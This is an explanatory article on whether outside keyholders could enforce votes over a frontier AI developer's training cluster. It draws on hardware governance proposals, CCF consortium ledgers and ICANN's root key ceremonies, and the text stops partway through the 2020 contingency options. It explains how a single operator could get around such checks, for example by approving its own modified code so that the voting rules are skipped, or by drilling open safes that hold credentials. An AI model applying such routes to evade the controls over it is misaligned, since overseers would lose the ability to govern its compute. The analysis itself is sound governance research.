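# Outside votes over a frontier developer's training cluster: could they check a single operator?

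## What would it mean for outsiders to vote on a training cluster?

A training cluster is a large group of servers, joined by a fast network, on which a company (the developer) trains an AI model. Clusters for the most capable ("frontier") models contain many thousands of specialised chips called accelerators. The developer ordinarily runs the cluster on its own authority. To expand capacity, its engineers install servers and add them to the list of participating machines. To change how the model learns, they edit the training code and send the new version to the machines. The system does not need an outsider's approval to carry out either step. Regulation has not changed this much. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, and that none has set up an independent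 technical way to check those figures.

Multiparty control is a proposal to enforce outside consent technically. Governments, auditors or partner firms would each hold a cryptographic key, and the cluster would not admit a new server or run new code until enough of them had signed. There appears to be no public example of a training cluster that works this way, but confidential ledgers, such as those that run on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), enforce votes of this kind among the members of a consortium. It is unclear whether the method still works when one company owns the machines and wants to avoid seeking consent.

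### The parts of a machine-enforced vote

A node is one server with its processors and accelerators, for example a rack-mounted machine with eight accelerators. The operator is whoever physically runs the nodes, which may be a cloud company that rents them to the developer, or the developer itself if it has its own data centre. The hard case is when the developer is the operator, because the vote then has to bind the party with physical access to the machines.

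Voters in another city cannot see what a node is doing, and they may not want to take the operator's word for it. The usual remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's other software cannot read or alter. Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide TEEs on ordinary processors, and NVIDIA's H100 accelerator also has one.

A TEE also produces evidence about what is inside it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, in effect a short fingerprint, of the code loaded there, so changing one line of a training script changes the hash. An attestation is a signed statement that code with a given measurement is running on a given genuine device. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) explains why the signature can be trusted. Each chip holds a unique secret from manufacture and derives an identity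 key from it at start-up. The manufacturer certifies the public half of the identity key, and the identity key is used to certify the keys that sign attestations. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer can therefore check an attestation from a server they have never visited.

Attestation on its own only informs people. Key release makes it enforceable by withholding a secret that the job needs until the attestation matches an approved policy. In CITADEL++, the joint-training system in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024), the owners of the datasets and of the model upload everything in encrypted form. A key service checks each training component's attestation, compares it with the session the owners agreed on, and sends the keys only if they match, so a component that fails the check can't read the files.

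Votes could be counted under a k-of-n threshold, where approval takes any k of the n voters. In a two-of-three scheme, two voters can act even if the third is absent or opposed. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small software test of this rule with three keyholders, for orders to halt AI agents rather than for training. In the scenario where two signatures were required and only one keyholder had signed, the software rejected all 1,000 events. It also caught attempts to count one key twice, so an attacker would need k separate keys. Counting votes is the easy part of the problem, though, and the test doesn't show whether a machine will act on the count when its owner would prefer a different result.

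### Starts, machines and code

Outsiders could vote on whether a training run starts, which machines are in it, or what code those machines run. Most people probably picture the first kind of vote, in which the developer describes a planned run and the voters decide whether it is too dangerous to start. A vote on machines is narrower and decides whether a specific server, identified by its device key, may join. A vote on code decides whether software with a specific hash may run.

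A chip only performs arithmetic, and nothing in that arithmetic marks a training run as dangerous. The first hour of an enormous run may look much like the first hour of a modest one. But device keys and code hashes are exact strings, so a machine can check them against an approved list. A vote on whether to start a run therefore has to be enforced by controlling which nodes join the cluster and what code they run. The voters approve a written description of the run, and their signatures count only for the nodes and code that match it. If they want the run to stop at a certain size, the code or the terms of the approval must include that limit.

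One small version of this appears in *Chiron* (2018), a design for private training on a rented service. The TEEs that do the training and the server that coordinates them first attest to one another. The server then compares the user's public key reported by each TEE, and training does not begin if the keys differ.

Vaswani and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the chip company Graphcore, built something closer to a vote into an accelerator. Their experimental extensions let parties who distrust one another train a model together. Each party can compile the training code for itself and confirm that it gets the same files as everyone else. It then reads the chip's attestation and, if satisfied, sends its encryption keys and a secret random number. A security unit on the board combines all the random numbers into the key that protects the run's checkpoints (saved copies of the half-trained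 model). Nobody can resume from a checkpoint unless every party supplies its number again, so this is in effect an n-of-n vote on whether training continues. On a development board, the extensions slowed training by less than 5%.

But the design is meant to protect the owners of data and models from whoever hosts the chips. Each party can block the job because it contributes something the others lack. A lone developer with its own data, code and weights needs no one else's key. The chip also has a normal mode without these protections. The owner could reset the chip, which wipes its memory and returns it to that mode, and then start again without the partners. Outside votes would constrain such a developer only if the accelerator itself could not do large-scale work without the voters' signatures.

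### From the "start switch" to flexHEG

In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues proposed roughly this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper's 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, among other places. They suggested dividing control over a metaphorical "start switch" for large training runs among several parties, or giving it to a governing third party. Digital "votes" and "vetoes" would decide how large amounts of computing power are used, both to train models and to run them. The mechanism would be a multisignature protocol, a cryptographic scheme in which an instruction is valid only if several parties sign it. Modified chips would start processing a workload only once all parties had signed it. They named government regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible holders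 of the signing rights.

They called the idea speculative and said that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. Their precedent was the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that takes more than one authorised person to open. The parallel seems somewhat loose, because a government uses those locks to restrain its own personnel, whereas here outsiders would restrain an owner.

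The paper also raises two objections to its own proposal. First, dividing control of the switch makes it harder for one actor to do something reckless, but it gives each veto-holder great power over technical progress, and giving many stakeholders a veto has blocked desirable projects in other fields. Second, voters need to know enough about a run to judge it, but the details may be commercially sensitive. Sastry and colleagues hoped that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it, might help. The problem is acute for votes on code, because a voter who sees only a hash can confirm that the code is the version under discussion but can't tell whether it is safe.

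In April 2025 three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) described hardware that could implement the switch. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposed sealing an auditable "guarantee processor" into a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator, where it could check and enforce rules on the accelerator's use. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states might set those rules. One possible rule would require a particular training run to have a licence signed by any one of a set of governments, by a majority of them, or by all of them. The threshold can therefore be chosen, whereas Sastry and colleagues had described unanimity. The flexHEG reports, too, reserved multilateral approval of large runs for cases where milder measures had failed.

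They also concluded that the only reliable remote off-switch is one that works by withholding permission. A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a message telling it to stop, whereas a licence can expire without any message. An outside vote can therefore constrain an owner only if it is a vote to let the chips keep running.

The companion report *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) starts from a configuration in which every member of a set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign each update to the guarantee processor's firmware. This is a vote on code, and it affects every later run on the chip. Another companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), includes encrypted cluster formation among the technical components, and a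 vote on cluster membership would apply to that component.

A few months later, Belfield (2025), one of Sastry's co-authors, put the idea to a different use in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He placed multiparty control in the third of four phases of a "Secure Chips Agreement", an export regime modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chips for a frontier run would start working only after all parties had approved the workload, which Belfield compared to "distributing a veto". He argued that this would make smuggled chips useless to whoever received them. Restraining a lawful owner inside the agreement is a separate problem, and probably a harder one, because that owner has a legitimate claim to use the chips for most purposes.

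### Where the proposal stands in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated them on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari placed multiparty cryptographic control of training runs on the lowest step, for concepts without a clear route to implementation, and found no prototype. The review lists four open questions: how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay the approval would add. Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

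The low rating needs explaining, because Ansari rates a chip that needs a periodic licence from a single regulator higher, at "requires R&D", and thinks simpler versions on existing commercial TEEs are near-term. Requiring several signatures instead of one adds little cryptography. The added difficulties are mostly institutional, including the open questions about silent signatories and who chooses the signatories. Delay seems a minor problem when starting a run that will last weeks, but it could be a major one for membership if a broken server's replacement has to wait for three governments before it can join.

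Neither the single-licence chip nor cluster-scale attestation is finished. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that confidential computing did not yet support jobs spanning several accelerators, although NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari still treated this as the central limitation a year later.

Research published around or after Ansari's review does not seem to change the conclusion. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), also from April, describes full chip-native governance as not yet available for most hardware. A June survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lists the enforcement of blockchain-based votes over model training as an open research question. In August, *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposed a compute licence whose signing key a threshold of stakeholder representatives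 could hold, and sensibly warned that whoever holds the key is the governing authority. The licence is only a proposal, and it concerns AI agents already in use. The October test with Alice, Bob and Carol is working software, but it is not connected to a training cluster. A company could have run a private experiment that does not appear in this literature.

The value of such a scheme would depend on whether the developer could still do what the voters had forbidden, and whether anyone would notice. Suppose the voters reject a new version of the training code. If the accelerators also work without the voters' signatures, as Graphcore's experimental chip does in its normal mode, the developer can load the rejected version anyway and the vote is only advisory. An advisory vote may still influence the developer if ignoring it leaves evidence that the voters can see, since a developer may care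 about its contracts, its regulators or its reputation.

Even if the accelerators do stop without a signature, the developer may own others outside the scheme. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for verifying rules on training, observed that a company could disclose records of its large runs without proving that it had trained no other models. Aarne and Petrie likewise treat stockpiles of chips without guarantee processors as a separate threat, which calls for chip registries and intelligence work. Assurance that no relevant training takes place on machines outside the governed cluster is called completeness, and signatures inside the cluster cannot provide it.

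## How do confidential ledgers let a consortium approve nodes and code?

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is open-source software for running a shared database on machines that the database's owners do not control. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of several banks that keep accounts together. Customers can credit, debit and transfer money, but only a financial regulator can run an audit that names account holders whose funds exceed some limit. None of the banks would want a rival, or the cloud company hosting the machines, to secretly change the code that controls these operations. CCF therefore makes the banks vote on changes, and the machines enforce the result. Most of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft, which runs services such as Azure Confidential Ledger on CCF.

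CCF separates three roles. Operators start and maintain the nodes. Users send requests, such as a transfer. Members each hold a signing key and vote on who may use the service, which nodes belong to it and what code those nodes run. A member does not need their own machine, let alone a TEE.

CCF is relevant to a cluster with one operator because it separates members from operators. Many blockchains protect their integrity by spreading nodes among the participants, and they typically stay correct only while two-thirds of the nodes follow the protocol. Howard and colleagues thought this unrealistic in the cloud, where the participants do not all run nodes. CCF relies on TEEs instead, so one company can own every machine without having a vote.

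Each node runs the application inside its TEE and records every change to the data in an append-only ledger. One node, the primary, puts the changes in order and copies them to the others. If it fails, the remaining nodes elect a new primary without a vote by the members. The primary also regularly signs a Merkle root, a single hash computed from the whole ledger so far. A change becomes final once a majority of nodes hold both the change and a signature that covers it. Editing an old entry on disk later changes the root, so the signature no longer matches. CCF encrypts the application's data by default but writes proposals and votes in plain text, so an auditor can check who approved what without a decryption key.

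### The constitution and the ballots

The voting rules are themselves a program, written in JavaScript, called the constitution. The members agree on it before the service starts and give the file to the operators. In its documentation, Microsoft describes three functions that every constitution needs:

- `validate` checks that a proposal is well formed, for example that each action in it exists. It works from the proposal alone and has no access to the database.
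- `resolve` takes the proposal and the votes so far, and returns "accepted", "rejected" or "open". It can read the database, for instance to look up a member's role, but it can't change anything.
- `apply` carries out an accepted proposal and can write to the database.

A proposal is a short document listing one or more actions, such as adding a member or trusting a node. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* explains that members sign both their proposals and their ballots, and that a ballot is a small program that returns true or false. The simplest ballot always returns true. A more careful one might approve renewing a node's certificate only if the new one lasts no more than 365 days, or might check that the proposal matches, word for word, the one the member reviewed offline.

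Each member can vote once on a proposal. When a new ballot arrives, CCF reruns every ballot against the current state of the database and passes the tally to `resolve`, so a conditional vote can change before the decision. Members don't have to be online at the same time. The proposer can withdraw a proposal while it is open, but it stays on the record. A member who belongs to several consortia can tie a proposal to one service so that nobody can reuse it on another.

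### Approving a new version of the code

When programmers fix a bug and compile a new version of CCF, the new version has a new measurement. On Intel's SGX processors, a member proposes the action `add_node_code` with that measurement as its argument, and the others vote. If the proposal passes, `apply` writes the measurement into a public table of code that may join the service. In Howard and colleagues' listing, `add_node_code` also cancels every other open proposal, presumably so that votes cast before the change do not carry over.

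The vote only permits new nodes to join with the new code; it doesn't change the nodes already running. Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* describes the process for a service with three nodes. After the vote, the operators start three more nodes with the new version, and the members admit them, which brings the service to six. The operators and members then retire the three old nodes one at a time. Finally, the members remove the old measurement from the table.

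Until that final step, both versions can join. *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes the same overlap for attested software in general. The old version stays valid so that operators can go back to it if the new one fails. But this also means that a version with a known security hole remains admissible until somebody removes it.

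AMD's processors need different actions. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* lists one for approving the measurement and another for approving the hash of a security policy, which fixes what the software container on the node may do. On Microsoft's own cloud, a small virtual machine launches the container, adding a further layer. For that layer, CCF can require that the new node's endorsement comes from the same issuer as before, so the members rely on the issuer and do not vote on each version. A consortium would have to check which layers its votes cover to know exactly what it has approved.

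### Admitting a node

Approved code is necessary for joining but not sufficient, because the members also vote on the individual machine. In the sequence that Microsoft's *Running a CCF Service* sets out for a service that is already open to users:

1. The operator starts the new node, which generates its own key pair. The hash of its public key becomes its identifier.
2. The new node opens an encrypted connection from its TEE to the TEE of an existing node and sends its attestation.
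3. The existing node verifies the attestation and checks the measurement against the approved table. If both are in order, it records the new node as "pending".
4. A member proposes `transition_node_to_trusted` with the node's identifier, and the members vote. Meanwhile the new node keeps asking whether it has been accepted.
5. Once the vote passes, the next reply to the new node contains the ledger secret and the service's private key. The node then starts copying the ledger.

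The vote has force because CCF withholds two secrets from a node until step 5. The service's private key lets a node prove to users that it belongs to the service, and the ledger secret decrypts the application's data. CCF keeps the private key only in the memory of the TEEs, so the operator has no copy to hand over. The operator could still switch on a machine that the members had rejected, but users' software would not accept it as part of the service, and the machine could not read private data. An operator who runs a database for banks cannot do the job without both secrets, unlike a developer that trains on its own data.

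Howard and colleagues tested replacing a failed node on a service with three nodes and three members. They killed the primary node, and the two surviving nodes elected one of themselves as the new primary. A fourth node requested to join. One member submitted a single proposal to trust the new node and remove the dead one, and it passed once two members had voted for it. The ledger shows about 10,700 transactions while the new node awaited acceptance, so the service kept working during the vote. But a test script cast the votes, so the experiment can't show how long a regulator would take.

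Such votes could be frequent. A CCF node that crashes is not allowed to resume from its own disk, because the disk could hold an out-of-date copy of the ledger. It has to rejoin with a new identity, which takes another vote under the default constitution. These extra votes are tolerable for a service with three or five nodes.

Members also have no vote on individual nodes until they have voted to open the service to users. Before then, any node with a valid attestation and approved code joins immediately. According to Microsoft's *Intel SGX*, the first node adds its own measurement to the table of approved code, so the operator chooses the first entry. Members can read the table and the constitution before voting to open the service, but a member who votes without checking them accepts whatever the operator installed.

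Members can vote to retire a node, but this protects less than refusing to admit it, because the node has already held the ledger secret. Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* suggests that members generate a new ledger key when they remove nodes. CCF then encrypts later transactions with a key that the retired node never received, but this doesn't protect data that the node could already read.

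### Four members, three votes

The default constitution accepts a proposal when a strict majority of members has voted for it. In one example in the documentation, three members decide whether to admit a fourth. The first member submits the proposal and then votes for it, since proposing does not count as a vote. The second votes against and the third in favour, so the fourth is admitted by two votes to one. Once the new member has confirmed its membership, a proposal needs three votes instead of two. Microsoft's *Governance* gives the threshold for four equal members as 4/2 + 1.

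Any two of the four can therefore block a proposal, but one can't. If one of them is a government whose consent the consortium regards as essential, the members could adopt Microsoft's sample constitution with a veto, which still needs three votes in favour but rejects a proposal as soon as anyone votes against it. The two rules give these results:

| Votes among four members | Strict majority | Strict majority with veto |
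|---|---|---|
| Three for, one yet to vote | Accepted | Accepted |
| Two for, two against | Stays open | Rejected |
| One against, then three for | Accepted | Rejected |

Under the rule in the first row, a member that votes slowly can lose its chance to veto. CCF calls `resolve` after every ballot and applies an accepted proposal immediately. If three members vote in favour on Monday morning, the proposal takes effect then, and the fourth can no longer veto it. The sample rule therefore protects a member only if it objects quickly, which a government that has to consult its own experts first may be unable to do. To protect a slow member, the constitution would have to require that member's positive vote, but the member could then block any proposal by not voting.

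Under a plain majority, three members can also change the rules that protect the fourth. In the default constitution, amending the constitution and adding a member are ordinary actions, so three allies could rewrite the voting threshold or admit more allies. The sample veto covers these proposals, but it also covers urgent security patches, and a member could use it to block its own removal. Because `resolve` can apply different rules to different actions, a consortium could require unanimity for amendments and a simple majority for replacing a broken machine.

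### Recovery after a collapse

If a majority of the nodes fail at once, CCF can't commit any more transactions, including votes. The operators can restart the service from a surviving copy of the ledger, but that copy contains the ledger secret only in encrypted form. CCF encrypts the secret with a wrapping key and splits that key into n shares, one for each member who takes part in recovery. Any k shares are enough to rebuild the wrapping key, and fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

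The usual method of dividing a key in this way encodes it in a curve. If k is two, the curve is a straight line, the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but one share alone is consistent with every possible key. For a larger k, the method uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

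Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* describes the restart in two phases. The operators first start a node in recovery mode, which restores the public part of the ledger, including the constitution and the record of past votes. The restarted service has a new identity, so users can tell that a recovery has happened. The members then vote on whether to accept it, in a proposal that names the old and new identities. After the vote, they decrypt and submit their shares, and the TEE reassembles the wrapping key. Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares* notes that the members who submit shares do not have to be the ones who voted for the recovery.

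The number of shares needed to recover the private data is separate from the number of votes. If nobody sets it when the service starts, CCF uses the initial number of members. A consortium of four would then need all four shares, and one lost key would leave the data unreadable after a collapse. The protection this threshold gives depends on the voting rule, because members can vote to lower it to as little as one while the service is running. With a simple majority, three of the four members could let any single member unlock the data after a collapse.

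A dishonest operator could also exploit recovery, because the operator chooses which copy of the ledger to restart from, and Howard and colleagues do not guarantee that a recovery preserves every committed transaction. If the members voted last week to ban a version of the code, an older copy might not include the ban. Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide* says that in version 6.0 a node started in recovery mode fills in the rules for joining from its own software and hardware, as the first node of a new service does. The operator still can't read the private data without the members' shares, but this protection depends on members checking the restarted node's attestation and comparing its ledger with their own records before they send their shares.

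### What CCF assumes about the operator

Howard and colleagues give an unusually explicit threat model, which lists who might attack and what the designers take for granted. They do not trust the machines hosting the nodes, or the operators who run them, to keep the data secret and correct. They also distrust users, the disks, the operating systems, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the firmware that starts the computer, and any other program on it. They don't need to trust any individual member either, provided that the consortium contains several independent parties and has a suitable constitution.

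They do trust the hardware, its manufacturer, and any TEE that has passed attestation. They also assume that standard cryptography is secure and that both CCF and the application are implemented correctly.

Trusting the hardware is a substantial assumption. Researchers had published several attacks on SGX that could compromise the secrecy or correctness of what runs inside it. The CCF team applied the available fixes and acknowledged that more attacks might appear. Someone with a working attack on the processor could extract the service key and would not need the members' votes.

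The model assumes that operators won't deliberately stop or slow the service, because an operator can always unplug it and the members can't restore it by voting. This is a serious gap for a bank. It is less serious for voters who want to restrain the operator, because a ledger that is switched off can't approve anything, except when they want to withdraw a permission they have already given. An operator who shuts down the ledger can keep a vote to remove a node from taking effect. Petrie and colleagues' expiring licences avoid this problem.

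### Operators with and without a vote

Microsoft describes two likely arrangements between operators and members. In the first, the operators are not members. They start the service, hand it over for the members to open, and suggest new nodes when old ones fail. They can't add members or users or update the code, even to fix a security hole. The members don't have to trust them with the data. This arrangement causes delays, because the members must vote on every replacement machine and patch.

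In the second arrangement, one or more operators are members with special powers. The documentation calls these operators "operating members". Under Microsoft's sample constitution, an operating member can add nodes, retire them and approve new versions of the code without asking anyone. The service gets patches faster, but the other members have to trust the operator.

The constitution can still deny an operating member other powers, such as adding members and users or completing a recovery. In one sample constitution, operators can't hold recovery shares, and their votes don't count toward the majority. It also creates an operator provisioner, a member who can appoint and dismiss operators but can't do anything else alone. Customers could use that role to choose who runs the machines after a disaster.

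A frontier developer that runs its own cluster would presumably ask for the second arrangement, and it would have a reasonable case. Machines fail, security patches are urgent, and the developer's staff handle both.

### How a code update can undo the other limits

In the same documentation, Microsoft warns that an operating member's power to update code weakens every limit the constitution puts on that member. The constitution is a program, and CCF's own code runs it and enforces its decisions, so whoever can replace CCF's code can replace the part that enforces those decisions.

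Suppose that an operating member may approve code alone but needs a majority to add a user. It could write a version of CCF that skips `resolve` for its own requests, approve that version's measurement, and start a node that runs it. Because the attestation is genuine and the measurement is on the approved list, the new node would receive the service key and the ledger secret. After retiring the old nodes, the operator could add any user without a majority. If the modified version also copied out the ledger secret, the operator could decrypt the ledger without the members' recovery shares. All of this could happen with the TEE working as designed, because attestation establishes which code is running, not whether that code enforces the members' voting rules.

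The other members can see some of this, because the public ledger records the approval of the new measurement with the operator's signature. If the table of approved code has not changed, they can be confident that the operator has kept to its other limits, but if it has, they would need the source code to find out what the new version does.

Microsoft's warning mentions work on a service to deal with the problem. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, several of whom also wrote CCF, has since proposed one. When researchers disclose a vulnerability, providers have to distribute the patch quickly, so they can't realistically wait for every user to review it. The proposed Code Transparency Service instead keeps a public, append-only ledger of where code came from. Anyone who suspects a breach of trust could then audit the attested code, including its updates,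 dependencies and build tools, and hold the provider responsible.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a similar general design in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (2026). In this design, a software provider signs a statement about a release and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to the ledger and returns a receipt. A user could then refuse to deal with a node unless its code came with both a receipt and an attestation.

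CCF can already produce receipts of this kind. Each receipt contains a signed Merkle root and the few hashes needed to connect one entry to it, about 20 for a ledger of a million entries. *COSE Receipts with CCF*, a draft by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues that is no longer active, proposes a common format for them. Microsoft still includes the idea in its public case for the technology. Russinovich (2026), another of CCF's authors, presented code transparency at an industry conference as a way to "know and audit what software has accessed data".

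A transparency service records the update but does not prevent it. The operating member in the example could still register its dishonest version, obtain a receipt and run it. But the version would leave a permanent public trace, and an auditor who obtained the source could later establish what it did. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) similarly argues that transparency does not ensure security, as the serious flaws found in open-source software show, but that scrutiny can find problems sooner and is better than naive trust. For banks whose contracts can be enforced in court, the prospect of exposure is probably a strong deterrent. It would be a weaker one where the harm is done before anyone has read the code.

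Members who want to prevent the update can keep the vote on code for themselves and let the operator control only which nodes join or leave. Howard and colleagues mention a constitution in which one member, who is also an operator, can add or remove nodes alone. If the same constitution still requires a majority for `add_node_code`, the operator can replace a broken machine within minutes, but only with one that runs code the other members have approved. Security patches would still have to wait for the members to read and approve them.

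## Has shared approval ever constrained the party that runs the machines?

There appears to be no public record of outsiders voting down a machine or code version that an operator wanted to use. Such votes may still constrain operators, since an operator who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. Public records do partly show whether an operator could have gone ahead without the voters' approval, what it would have lost by doing so, and who would have noticed.

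Two cases have enough documentation to examine. Microsoft hosts CCF ledgers for customers on machines it runs. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the most important key in the domain name system on its own premises, and outside volunteers hold credentials for using it.

### Microsoft's hosted ledgers

The service closest to a consortium of banks was Azure Managed CCF, which entered public preview in November 2023, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the preview of Azure Managed Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023). Microsoft first offered it in West Europe and South Central US. Customers supplied the application, agreed on a constitution and voted on changes, while Microsoft ran three or more nodes for them. In its *Overview of Azure Managed Confidential Consortium Framework*, Microsoft promised a "public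 and auditable" voting process and a limited role for the operator.

Microsoft still had a large role. When it announced the service, it said it would handle code upgrades and disaster recovery for customers who wanted help with the infrastructure. Because of the code-update loophole in CCF, customers' ability to constrain Microsoft depended largely on whether it needed their vote before an upgrade. Microsoft's public descriptions of the service don't make this clear.

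Microsoft's tutorial *Add and remove members from an Azure Managed CCF resource* gives some idea of who the members were. It lists two members of a sample service. One is the customer, called "member0", and the other is "Microsoft Azure", which is labeled as an operator. Only Microsoft's entry has an encryption key, which CCF uses to deliver a member's share of the recovery secret. In a service set up this way, Microsoft would hold the only share, and the customer would have none to withhold after a collapse. The form for adding a member has a field for an encryption key, but the tutorial leaves it blank, so a customer who copied the example would have given the new member a vote but no share.

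A customer could have caught Microsoft exceeding its role. Microsoft encouraged customers to download the ledger and check it with open-source scripts, and an unexpected approval of new code would have shown up there. The public would have depended on the customer to report it. By exceeding its role, Microsoft would have risked its reputation with the banks and healthcare companies it hoped to attract. None of these documents mentions a customer refusing a proposal, but product documentation wouldn't normally include that.

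Microsoft is withdrawing Managed CCF. It will no longer update or support the service and has moved the documentation to an archive, but it has not given a shutdown date. No constitution could have given the customers a vote on this, though a consortium could continue with the open-source software if it found someone else to run the nodes.

Microsoft recommends Azure Confidential Ledger as the replacement and still lists it with usage-based pricing. Each ledger belongs to one customer, who creates it and manages its users. Microsoft suggests using it for records such as money transfers or changes to access permissions, and claims that not even Microsoft is "above" the ledger. According to Microsoft's *Azure confidential ledger FAQ*, Microsoft has no access to user management once the ledger exists. Connections also end inside the TEE, so Azure's administrators can't read them.

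These limits on the operator are real, but the TEE and the code inside it impose them. The documentation describes no outside vote on that code. The FAQ mentions recovery key shares without naming the holders. In 2024, Microsoft's *Architecture* still referred to an optional consortium feature that would support several parties "in the future". The current version does not mention it.

On the public evidence, customers of Microsoft's remaining service cannot refuse a new version of its code. Russinovich instead proposes automating upgrades of confidential services with Microsoft Signing Transparency, a ledger of signed software that Microsoft manages. Microsoft's notice gives no reason for dropping the consortium service. Microsoft may have dropped it because of low demand, which would be weak evidence about whether the votes worked.

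### Outsiders with keys to ICANN's deposit boxes

The domain name system lets a computer find the machine behind a name such as a website address. Its top level is the root zone, a file listing the servers for endings such as .com and .nl. The system originally had no strong protection against forged answers, so engineers added digital signatures, known as DNSSEC, that let software check whether an answer is genuine. The chain of signatures starts from one key, the root key-signing key. Anyone who could use it secretly could vouch for forged records at the top of the system.

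An ICANN affiliate operates this key using ICANN's premises and staff, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020). (IANA is the ICANN function that maintains the root zone and other internet registries.) ICANN is therefore in much the same position as a developer that owns its cluster. The key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign with a key without revealing it. The modules are kept at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

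About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites for a signing ceremony. The device signs a set of keys that includes one belonging to Verisign, the company that signs the root zone. The signatures expire, like the chip licences that Petrie and colleagues proposed, so ICANN has to keep holding ceremonies.

The volunteers come from the technical community, and nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign may apply. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 crypto officers, seven for each site, from countries including Chile, Sweden, Tanzania and Sri Lanka. There are also seven recovery key share holders and 12 backups. Three of a site's seven officers must normally attend. Together with the other roles, the 2020 practice statement required at least seven people for a ceremony:

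| Role | How many must take part | What they give access to |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator and internal witness | One of each | The safe room |
| Safe security controllers | One from each of two pairs | The safes holding the devices and smart cards |
| Crypto officers | Three of seven | The deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate the device |

IANA estimated the chance of a dishonest group filling all these roles at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The calculation multiplies several probabilities, including a chance of about 0.4% that at least three of seven officers are dishonest and about 10% that at least one of a given pair of controllers is. If only one person is available for each of the two roles at the door, the result is roughly one in 11 million.

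But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if people turn dishonest independently, so the calculation suits a conspiracy of individuals better than a decision by the organisation. If ICANN could instruct everyone in the other roles, the combined probability would rise to the officers' 0.4%, about one in 270. The same problem would arise if a developer's employees counted as separate voters in a cluster scheme.

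The officers also control less than the word "keyholder" suggests. Slides published by RIPE (2020), a forum for European network operators, show that the smart cards stay in deposit boxes inside the operator's own safe, and each officer takes home only the mechanical key to a box. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires every component needed to activate the devices to be on site, and publicly lists 11223344 as the PIN for every card. Anyone who gets into the safe and forces open three boxes therefore has everything needed to activate a device.

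This seems to be deliberate. Davies (2020), then head of IANA's services, explained in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the design is meant mainly to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace the key if it detects a break-in. Replacing the key is a big job because it means updating signature-checking software all over the world. But if outsiders can respond to misuse in this way, the officers provide much of their protection by making secret misuse difficult.

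The recovery key share holders have stronger cryptographic protection. Any five of the seven can rebuild the master key that decrypts the backups, and all seven must prove once a year that they still have their shares. ICANN needs them only to restore a device's contents, so they have no say over an ordinary ceremony.

The volunteers also don't control the rules. A committee of representatives from ICANN and its affiliate can amend the practice statement, and its amendments take effect when published. The committee also decides whether a change is important enough to need public notice. In CCF, by contrast, an operator needs the members' votes to amend the default constitution.

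### The ceremonies of 2020

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff tried to replace the lock on one of the safes but could not open the safe. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling it open. One of the officers present described the episode in *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, and noted that drilling is the manufacturer's recommended method and that the tools and instructions are readily available. Three officers were able to stay on, and the ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February.

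Nobody had refused anything, and the officers took part as usual. But the incident gives a rough idea of how long a high-security safe can keep its owner out. According to Davies's slides, ICANN had also previously drilled open the deposit boxes of two officers who had resigned. An officer who leaves with the key therefore can't lock ICANN out permanently.

The pandemic disrupted the next ceremony, due on 23 April in Culpeper. Most officers could not travel, and the existing signatures would run out. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), a board resolution, set out four options in order of preference:

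- Option A was to hold the ceremony as planned.
- Option B was to find a date when all three US-based officers for Culpeper could attend.
- Option C was to hold it in El Segundo with staff from the Los Angeles area and without the required number of officers in the room.
- Option D was to stop signing the root zone altogether.

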